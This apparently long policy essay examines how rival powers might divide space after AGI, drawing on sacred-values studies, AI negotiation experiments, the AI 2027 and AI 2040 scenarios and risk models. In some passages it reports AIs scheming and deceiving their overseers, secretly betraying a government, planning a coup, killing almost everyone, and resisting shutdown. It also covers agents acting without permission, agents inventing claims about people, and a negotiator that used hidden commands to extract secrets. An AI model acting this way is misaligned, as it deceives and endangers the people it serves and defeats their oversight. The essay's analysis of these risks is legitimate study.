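| Israeli settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
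| Palestinian refugees | Give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Nearly everyone disliked the compromises, but some participants ruled them out no matter how much their own people would benefit. About 46 percent of settlers, 54 percent of students and 80 percent of refugees did so. Adding a material benefit made these participants angrier and increased their support for violent opposition. The other participants opposed the deal less when it came with money, as an economist would expect.

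In two further versions, for settlers and refugees, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without fear of attack. The absolutists reacted against that too. So a government that held something sacred might not give it up even for safety from a misaligned AI.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds of intense anger by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters among absolutist settlers. If half of those settlers would strongly support violence without the concession, about a fifth would with it. Refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Participants didn't think the concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so they seem to have valued the concessions for their own sake.

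Two officials said similar things in interviews in 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for what happened to Palestinians in 1948 before he would discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

A country that has lost the AGI race might therefore care most about its independence or equal status, and take a large payment, such as more galaxies, as an insult. The winner could instead offer recognition or an apology without giving up any resources.

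These concessions can still be hard to make, because a statement that calms one side can be a sacrifice for the other. In one version of the settlers' deal, Palestinians would make the symbolic concession of recognising the Jewish people's historic right to the land. In one version of the students' deal, recognising that right was the painful compromise.

### How firm the refusals are

Atran and Axelrod point out in *Reframing Sacred Values* that these surveys drew random samples from people living with the conflict, while researchers in this field more often rely on American student volunteers. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) reports that the same research group found material offers could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Results from an independent team would be more convincing, since one group may repeat its own mistakes.

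The deals were also hypothetical, and nobody lost anything by refusing them. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's real choices may not match their claims that something has infinite value. In August 2005, Israeli soldiers and police removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in roughly a week. Many had said they would never leave, but few resisted violently. The state forced them out, so this doesn't show that money would have persuaded them.

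Iran offers a closer test. The Dish lists the country's right to nuclear capability among the values for which material offers backfired. Yet in 2015 Iran's government accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium, so its leaders could say they had never surrendered the right. A deal over AGI might likewise offer a country material benefits for limiting what it does, without requiring it to formally renounce a claim it holds sacred.

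What people hold sacred, and how willing they are to fight for it, can also change. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports that about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate became less willing to fight and die for certain values, including sacred ones, after being told that their peers were less willing to do so. The news also outraged them. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* reports that, among 38 participants, those who were made to feel socially excluded became more willing to fight for values they had not considered sacred. Both samples are small, and both studies measured stated willingness to fight, not actual fighting.

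Iran's nuclear programme had no religious meaning when it began. Distant galaxies probably aren't sacred to many people today either, but they could become sacred if a government came to see its share of them as a matter of national honour. This is another reason to negotiate early and to avoid humiliating countries that fall behind.

### Accepting a rival's gain

Even people with no sacred values at stake may dislike a deal that helps a rival. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim asked Americans about hypothetical trade policies and varied which countries would gain or lose. Respondents cared more about gains to their own country than about the total across countries. Some of those who saw trade as a competition preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both, which means their k, in the example about spite,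 was above zero.

People can also care about how they rank against their neighbours. In a 1998 survey at the Harvard School of Public Health, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. If voters felt this way about galaxies, a government might turn down an even split that would give its people far more than they could use.

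People are less likely to refuse a poor offer when a lot of money is at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players often refuse offers below about a fifth of the total. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in poor villages in northeast India, with sums worth up to many months' wages, and reported in 2011 that refusals fell almost to zero at the highest stakes. This suggests that the loser of an AGI race might accept a small share even if it resented the terms. But the villagers weren't dealing with an old enemy, and a government has to answer to people who may care more about the insult than the loss.

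### Can AI negotiators find deals that people miss?

Forethought hopes that superintelligent delegates will find good trades that people overlook. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which about one in five agreements missed something that both sides wanted.

Yang and Nyarko tested an AI go-between with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which took effect only if both accepted. Both did in 65 of 75 pairs. People with the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

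The AI almost never changed the price. It added terms people had rarely thought to include, such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People could safely tell the AI their secrets because they had already settled the price. A buyer who urgently needs the domain, for example, would hide this while the price was still open. Rivals for AGI could copy the method by agreeing on their shares first, then asking an AI they both trusted to look for improvements.

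The experiment was an easy test. Participants could earn at most $6, and some of their satisfaction may have come from the attention they got in the interview. The AI also made no progress on the main point of conflict.

AI systems can also reach good deals with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which an AI buyer knew more about demand for a product than the AI seller did. The agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

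The agents' split of the surplus depended heavily on which company made them. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model got only 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models. If Washington and Beijing each used a model from their own country to negotiate, the terms might partly reflect tendencies that neither government had chosen.

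A leader in AI might also have the better negotiator. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more. Liang and Xu found that stronger OpenAI models had a similar advantage over weaker ones, but they did not find this consistently between models from different companies.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The agents then negotiated about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less of the value in those deals. The agent that took the most value cheated by using hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Opponents rated it among the worst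 4 percent to deal with.

The best all-round agent prepared carefully before each negotiation and protected its plans from this kind of attack. It reached agreement only 81 percent of the time, though that was among the highest rates in the competition. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't have people negotiate the same cases with each other, so the competition can't show whether AI finds deals that people would miss.

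Rival governments would probably each want their own AI to negotiate for them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) examined the possible downsides of this arrangement by testing five leading models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted different things from a shared resource. In some runs, one agent served everyone, and in others each user had a separate agent that could message the rest. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

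| Shared resource and measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls: patients handled successfully | 85% | 70% |

In larger groups, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. In a test with shared bookings and food orders, more than half of the runs with separate Claude agents included made-up claims about a person.

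Paliskara and colleagues closed some of these gaps. Groups of four and eight Claude agents did better than a single agent serving everyone when they had a lead agent told to create the most value overall. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71 to 95 percent. Rival governments would need much of the trust they lack to share an agent or a leader. The users in these tests weren't enemies, and their agents failed mostly because they coordinated poorly rather than because they bargained hard.

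Agents built on the same model can also make the same mistake together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Small changes can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running one OpenAI model completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs, and this rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number.

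None of these agents had to negotiate over anything sacred. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Yang and Nyarko describe, comes closer because it worked with people who held conflicting opinions. It collected each person's views privately and drafted joint statements. Participants preferred these to a human mediator's statements, and the groups moved towards agreement. An AI that could draft an apology or a form of recognition acceptable to both sides might help in conflicts where offering more resources makes things worse.

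## Scenarios: how AI 2027 and AI 2040 divide space between rivals

The AI agents in these experiments bargained over chairs, leases and web domains. Nobody can test how they would bargain over galaxies, but a few forecasters have written detailed stories about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a second story, about how the United States and China could avoid a race.

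### What a story can test

A proposal for two governments to share space can leave out who makes the first offer, what each side knows at the time and who guards the data centres in the meantime. A month-by-month story has to answer each of these questions somehow, so readers can judge whether the answers are believable. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has gamed it out even once.

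A story can't show how likely its ending is. If it depends on ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Adding detail makes a story easier to criticise but less likely to come true exactly as written. The *AI 2027* team thought AI might improve up to five times faster or slower than in their story. They foresaw the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, but that is very little evidence about how superintelligences would divide space.

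Writers can also miss important possibilities. A reader of the AI Futures Project's 2026 announcement pointed out that the new scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives to do so.

### AI 2027: two AIs make a deal

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain finds that its best model has been hiding research so it can make the next model loyal to itself. The company shuts it down and trains models whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 it has built Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want. DeepCent never slows down, and its model, DeepCent-2, is secretly misaligned.

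The two governments miss several chances to make a deal. In December 2027 their diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the available technology to catch cheating. Two months later OpenBrain's AI suggests a compromise that "achieves most of what each side wants", but the US president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose".

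In July 2028 DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants to spend the rest of time gathering power, computing resources and certain kinds of information. Safer-4 plans to help its overseers fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, though the story gives no exact shares. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government "in return for an extra few percent of resources".

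Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third one, Consensus-1, to enforce the bargain. They also write an attractive peace treaty to explain to the public why both countries should replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries swap their chips at the same pace, under international monitoring. Once most chips run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

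Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. The Chinese government therefore signs the treaty without knowing that its negotiator has betrayed it. Around 2030, the government falls to protests and a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

The bargain prevents a war but does nothing for the human side that lost the race. China's rulers lose their country, and a misaligned AI gets the share that might have gone to them. A real misaligned AI might not trade on such terms, but any government that lets an AI negotiate for it could lose its share in the same way.

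In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AIs on both sides are misaligned. They too propose to replace themselves with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which they say will aim for both countries to flourish. The countries replace their chips under international monitoring, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone. Inspectors could confirm which AI the chips were running but could not verify its goals.

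The AI Futures Project later published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which three American companies are racing and are within a month of one another. According to a reader's comment on it, Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources in space and another to 50 percent. People and companies divide the remaining quarter through ordinary human arrangements, such as buying asteroid mining rights.

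### AI 2040: a deal on Earth first

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, describes Plan A. They present it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although they intend its effects as predictions. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread what might otherwise happen in a single year over a decade or so.

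Scott Alexander, who contributed to both stories, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, since they would have customer records and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI had traced only about 78 percent to an owner. By Epoch's count, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips.

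The team calculates that a country secretly training a military AI on hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason the plan doesn't last longer, and another is that treaties tend to collapse. Alexander mentions New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and he expects an AI agreement to fall apart if governments spend fifty years doing nothing with it.

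Companies keep training AI, but both countries raise the capability limit together. Companies must also publish their research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the main way countries would decide what to regulate. Some readers worry that the published methods could make existing open models dangerous, and nobody could make the methods secret again.

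The deal also restricts AI-driven industry to zones that all the countries monitor, because otherwise a small difference in growth could ruin the balance. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal but grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. As a last resort, each country can destroy the other's AI computing power, an arrangement the team calls mutually assured compute destruction.

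In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people and use them to study alignment. Around 2040, once the countries are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and the Chinese government continue to make ordinary policy.

### How AI 2040 allots the galaxies

The division of space comes after all this, in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the team moved it out of the main story because a discussion of which kind of auction to use for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

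*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post, describes and criticises the arrangement. People around the world receive claims to resources in space, which they can keep or exchange for property on Earth. The supplement considers making everyone wait before they can sell, but calls this somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also includes a plan to give 10 percent of the resources to people who have behaved altruistically. Another option is to hand out resources in rounds, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on.

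Owners could do what they liked with their galaxies within a set of universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. The supplement says someone would still have to define these terms, and suggests that even a superintelligence might have to think hard about what counts as torture.

One reader put each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or two galaxies if 20 billion are reachable. The claim would be the same whichever country built AGI first, so it could lower the stakes of the race more than a negotiated split between governments would. As in Tomasik's example, a side that expects to bargain still has a strong reason to improve its odds of winning. The supplement warns that if people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will spend the most dangerous period competing for a better position instead of reducing risk.

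The altruism prize could itself cause competition. If one in a thousand of 8 billion people qualified, the winners would each get about 250 galaxies from the prize, while everyone else would get just over two. Many people would therefore try to look altruistic, and according to the LessWrong post, they would find ways to game the rules.

Handing out resources in rounds would let people correct mistakes, but it would also reward people for copying themselves to collect more claims. When a commenter raised this problem, the post's writer suggested counting all of a person's copies as one owner.

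### Would people sell their galaxies?

The LessWrong post objects most strongly to letting people sell their claims freely. If people can buy others' claims with money they made before AGI, today's inequality could become permanent. The writer thinks this would matter even if everyone was rich by present standards, because a digital mind could use extra energy to live longer. Someone with one galaxy would be "permanently sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner" than someone with a thousand. People who expected this would also have a reason to get rich quickly before AGI and to resist any safety rule that delayed them.

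Instead, the post's proposal would ban the sale of the basic share, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. Alternatively, governments could allot only the space within 1,000 light years now and leave the rest for later generations. That region contains very roughly ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people alive today, so nearly all of space would remain unallotted.

A ban on sales would have a drawback that the post mostly leaves out. Suppose 1 percent of people have linear values, and the rest would be content with a single solar system each. If nobody can sell, the 1 percent get only 1 percent of what they want. With free sale, they could get almost 100 percent, and the sellers would give up almost nothing they cared about. But if most people would want to live as long as physics allows, few would be content with a solar system, and those who sold early might regret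 it for a very long time.

The epilogue resembles Russia's voucher privatisation less than the post suggests. Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed money to live on. In *AI 2040*, everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would have to sell their galaxies in order to eat. If today's billionaires spent all of their $16 trillion, they could offer only about $1,600 for each of 10 billion galaxies, though they would probably be far richer by 2040. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

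*On owning galaxies* argues that property rights, and so claims like these, might not survive the arrival of superintelligence. It says that people who expect to exchange AI company shares for galaxies have "a huge lack of imagination for the future". If property rights did not survive, an equal claim would protect nobody unless an enforcer such as Forethought's nightwatchmen was already in place.

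### Who decides, and why the leader would sign

Plan A describes in detail how countries would monitor each other but includes very little about how they would settle disagreements. In one dispute in the story, countries stop a company from using a training method after a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, judges it unsafe. Critics object that a treaty should replace such power struggles with rules. They also think governments would hesitate to let a rival wreck their economy without knowing what steps would come first. Radar can detect a nuclear missile, but experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, and a country that depended less on AI might destroy everyone's chips just to get ahead.

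A member of the team replied that they had considered adding more structure and decided against it, but would gladly adopt a better design if someone proposed one. They think that openness and deterrence would still be much better than the present race. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Governments usually want to know how votes will work before they sign, and any tie-breaking rule that suits the United States will probably worry China.

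The story also takes for granted the hardest part of the negotiation, which is getting the United States to give up its lead. Alexander explains that America makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country has to behave believably. China has a clear reason to sign, because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie. One critic doubts even China's interest, since it already makes more batteries, robots and electricity than the United States and may not expect to lose. The team replies that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

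The United States could be harder to persuade to share space because of its lead in launch capacity. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. A country that could keep its rivals out of space would lose much less if talks over dividing the galaxies failed. Parrack expects the United States to develop this ability but refrain from using it.

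### Fanatics and dictators

Equal claims would give many galaxies to people whose values others find repugnant. In the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion, one reader objects to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The reader thinks that banning slavery and torture wouldn't come close to preventing the loss. For example, someone might fill a galaxy with beings created to worship him who, on a narrow reading of the rules, would be neither enslaved nor in pain.

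Another participant defends the arrangement by pointing out that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. The participant also expects dogmas to change over thousands of years. Critics reply that a believer could tell an AI to "keep me faithful to X", and others might copy him to prove their loyalty. The defender thinks this would affect only a small share of the galaxies, and suggests barring people from making permanent commitments without some understanding of what they are giving up.

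Alexander expects some countries might build their own values into their AIs, which would then bargain with other countries' AIs. A dictator could do more damage than a fanatic with two galaxies. One who controlled the claims of all 1.4 billion people in China would hold about a sixth of the total, or more than 3 billion galaxies. If his AIs were loyal and he never aged, neither rebellion nor death would end his rule.

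Some critics think any group of governments able to carry out Plan A would prefer a version that left them more power. The team accepts that AGI tends to concentrate power, but argues that a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single world dictator, and that open research would make secret takeovers harder. This is a reasonable defence of Plan A against an uncontrolled race, but it offers little to people living under a dictator who signs the agreement.

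A member of the team also suggested that superintelligent AIs might be able to solve nearly all of these moral problems, and that by then people should mostly leave them to the AIs. On this view, the epilogue is only an example of what the AIs might recommend. The team member admitted that AIs may not be good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

### Halting without dividing anything

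The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 avoids all these questions. It would stop the development of superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe, and it does not allot galaxies. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares it to treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the gases that damage the ozone layer. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and got access to nuclear power in return. Scher warns that these precedents are only partial and that the proposal is not routine.

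Two governments could sign such a treaty even if they disagreed completely about what space is for. But if it ended, they would have the same reasons to race as before, and they might race faster. A reader of *AI 2040* makes this criticism of Plan S, the alternative in which countries freeze AI capabilities but let chip technology improve. If available computing power doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years. The reader suggests restricting chip research and factories as well.

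A halt is also less attractive to the leader if the treaty doesn't divide space. Suppose the United States has linear values and an 80 percent chance of winning 10,000 units. Racing now would be worth 8,000 units if there were no risk of disaster. A halt would eventually be followed by a safe race at even odds, worth 5,000 units, so the United States should prefer a halt only if the risk of disaster from racing now is above 37.5 percent. If the treaty also guaranteed it 8,000 units, any risk of disaster would be enough. A promised share could therefore help persuade a leader to stop, if the leader believed the promise.

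Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A US government that agreed with him would do better to halt, even without a guaranteed share.

### Building one superintelligence together

Rivals could also build a single superintelligence that acts for both of them, as OscarD suggested in response to Forethought. *How to make the future better* recommends a multilateral AGI project so that no one country dominates the world after AGI, since even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. But according to the essay, such a project could also worsen an arms race, depending on how governments carried it out.

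Two countries that shared an AI wouldn't need to defend separate halves of the universe, and the AI could look for uses of resources that pleased both. But they would first have to decide whose wishes it should follow. The American committee in *AI 2027* wonders whether its AI could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoids answering.

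One possible answer is coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Some readers of *AI 2040* would prefer this to dividing space into private property. Others object that after a thousand years of reflection they might want things they now find alien, and they don't see why that future self should decide for them. One reader who likes the idea admits he can't yet explain it in a paragraph that most people would find fair. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because governments would have to justify a joint superintelligence to their citizens.

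A joint project might be safer than two separate ones. If each separate project had an independent 10 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI that took over everything, the combined risk would be 19 percent, versus 10 percent for an equally careful joint project. But a joint AI with slightly wrong values would spoil the whole universe, while in a division the same mistake might spoil only half. The partners would also have to design the joint AI while people could still check the work, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027* the two sides leave the design to their AIs.

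## Weighing two risks: the wrong winner and misaligned AI

Anyone deciding whether to race, share or halt has to compare two bad outcomes. A rival might win, or the AI might turn out to be misaligned, so that no human party wins. Let m be the chance of a misaligned outcome, and p a party's chance of winning if that doesn't happen. Let W, L and M be the values the party places on its own win, a rival's win and a misaligned outcome. Its expected value is

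(1 − m)[pW + (1 − p)L] + mM

In this illustration, m is 0.2, p is 0.5, W is 1 and M is 0, so a misaligned outcome is worth no more to the party than an empty universe. The value of m is a guess, but it is close to two published figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein) cites surveys of AI researchers that give a 19 percent chance of losing control of advanced AI and suffering human extinction or something similarly bad as a result.

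### What a better chance of winning is worth

If L is 0.1, the party's expected value is 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. Suppose it can raise p to 0.6 by cutting corners on safety. The term in brackets rises to 0.64, so the party breaks even if 1 − m falls to 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69. It would therefore accept up to about 11 more percentage points of misalignment risk. If bargaining lifts L to 0.9, the break-even value of 1 − m is 0.76/0.96, or about 0.79, and the party would accept less than 1 extra percentage point.

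The party's priorities also change with L. When L is 0.1, raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 0.072 to it, and cutting misalignment risk by ten points is worth 0.055. When L is 0.9, the same gain in its chance of winning is worth 0.008, and the same cut in risk is worth 0.095, about twelve times as much.

These results depend on L and M, which nobody has measured. The table shows how many extra percentage points of misalignment risk the party would accept to raise p from 50 to 60 percent, for different values of L and M.

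| Value of a rival's win | M = −1 | M = 0 | M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = −0.5 | 9 | 30 | any amount |
| L = 0.1 | 4 | 11 | 51 |
| L = 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| L = 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Bargaining matters most if it can move a party from the top rows to the bottom one. A party already near the bottom has little reason to take risks, even without a formal deal.

The example also assumes that a party must accept more danger to improve its odds. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use part of the lead for extra alignment work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this works only if China doesn't attack first and the US government cares about alignment once it is ahead. They see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration.

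Safety rules may also reduce the American lead less than people fear. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that their effect would be so small that nobody can be sure whether they would shrink the lead. Even with L at 0.1, a rule that lowered the United States' p by one point would be worth adopting if it also lowered m by about 1.3 points.

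### What a rival's win is worth

A loser with nothing left can't trade, so L may depend entirely on whether the winner chooses to share. MacAskill points out in *How to make the future better* that whoever controls superintelligence could become something like a world government. It might choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its AI models.

Suppose a rival has promised the loser terms worth 0.9, and the loser would get 0.1 if the rival broke the promise. If the loser thinks the promise has a 50 percent chance of being kept, L is 0.5, and the loser would accept 5 extra points of risk for the better odds of winning. At 75 percent, L is 0.7, and the loser would still accept nearly 3 points. A generous deal therefore leaves much of the motive for racing in place if the loser doubts that the rival will keep it.

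How much extra misalignment risk a party will accept depends on its values as well as its trust in the other side. In Forethought's example with 10,000 units, a party facing a winner who shares nothing would accept about 13 extra points of risk, whether its values are logarithmic or linear. If both sides reliably promise to hand over a tenth of their winnings, this falls to about 2 points for a party with logarithmic values but only to 11 for one with linear values.

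L can also be negative, for example if a cruel winner tortured its enemies or an autocrat used AI police to rule a miserable population that could never rebel. If L = −1 and the odds of winning are even, a party would accept any risk of misalignment for a better chance of winning. During the Cold War, some people expressed this view as "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way about AI might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

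Leaders may also set L lower than their citizens do. If the United States won and removed the Communist Party from power, China's leaders would lose nearly everything, even if most Chinese citizens lived well. Giving galaxies to the Chinese population wouldn't raise L much for those leaders, so MacAskill thinks an American offer would need to protect Chinese sovereignty as well as share the benefits.

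### Does it matter who wins?

People who favour racing usually think a rival's win would be terrible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes the fear behind it, that an authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage might abolish free elections around the world and make its control of the population permanent. The paper quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that Chinese dominance is "the single greatest risk of AI". The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* says "there is no second place". Amodei worries more about AI itself than Andreessen does, but his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI also lists autocracy among them, according to Quartz.

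The 2025 online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* includes more specific reasons to prefer an American win. Courts, journalists and voters can restrain an American president, and elections would give the country several chances to change course as AI took over people's work. The Chinese government controls the media, so the world might never hear about a dangerous accident there. Several contributors also point to the mass repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. One adds that far fewer people in China study how to control superintelligence. If so, a Chinese lead would raise m as well as giving Americans a low L.

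Other contributors think China might share the wealth from AGI more evenly, because American wages have stagnated for decades while the richest people have grown much richer. One reply is that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give money to consumers even in recessions.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told CNN that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, so he has a commercial reason to play down the rivalry. A LessWrong post from June 2026, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, reaches a similar view out of fear of rogue AI. It argues that a party obsessed with keeping power would treat a superintelligence as a threat and be quick to stop one it couldn't control. China is slowing its own AI companies by turning down Nvidia's H200 chips and publicising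 court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

The post's writer concedes that Chinese officials might hide a problem, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and still slightly prefers an American win. A reader objects that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty better than any human official could.

History gives some support to each side. The Lowy Institute observes that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear how much coming second or third mattered during the Cold War. The wartime comparison fits better if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, and the Cold War comparison fits better if rivals can catch up before the leader uses its lead.

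Policies rarely decide which of the two countries gets AGI, though. According to a contributor to the 2025 discussion, the usual choice is closer to whether China gets it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. Such a policy might move p by only a few points. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* adds that the United States could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than without a race, since an arms race can hurt both countries. China also might not be racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and think much of the race narrative comes from American technology companies.

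An American win might also bring an American dictator, which would make W less than 1 for most Americans. If W falls to 0.6 and L stays at 0.1, the acceptable extra risk falls only from 11 points to 10, because a lower W reduces both the benefit of winning and the value of the future that a misaligned AI would destroy.

The case for an American win relies partly on American courts and elections, and AGI could weaken both. A large gap between W and L is plausible, but nobody can be confident of its size.

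### Trade with a misaligned AI

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out and then disputes the usual argument for putting M near zero. According to that argument, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek control of everything, and human values may be fragile, meaning that an AI with slightly different values would create a future containing almost nothing people care about.

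M could be much higher if a misaligned AI would bargain as a human rival might. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, start from a prisoner's dilemma between people and a misaligned AI. Each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer peace. People want to switch off an AI that uses resources for goals they don't share. The AI expects this and resists, which gives people more reason to switch it off.

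Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. People could then trade computing power for, say, a cure for a cancer. Many small deals like this could make continued peace worth more to both sides than a war. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help either, because the AI couldn't rely on people to respect it.

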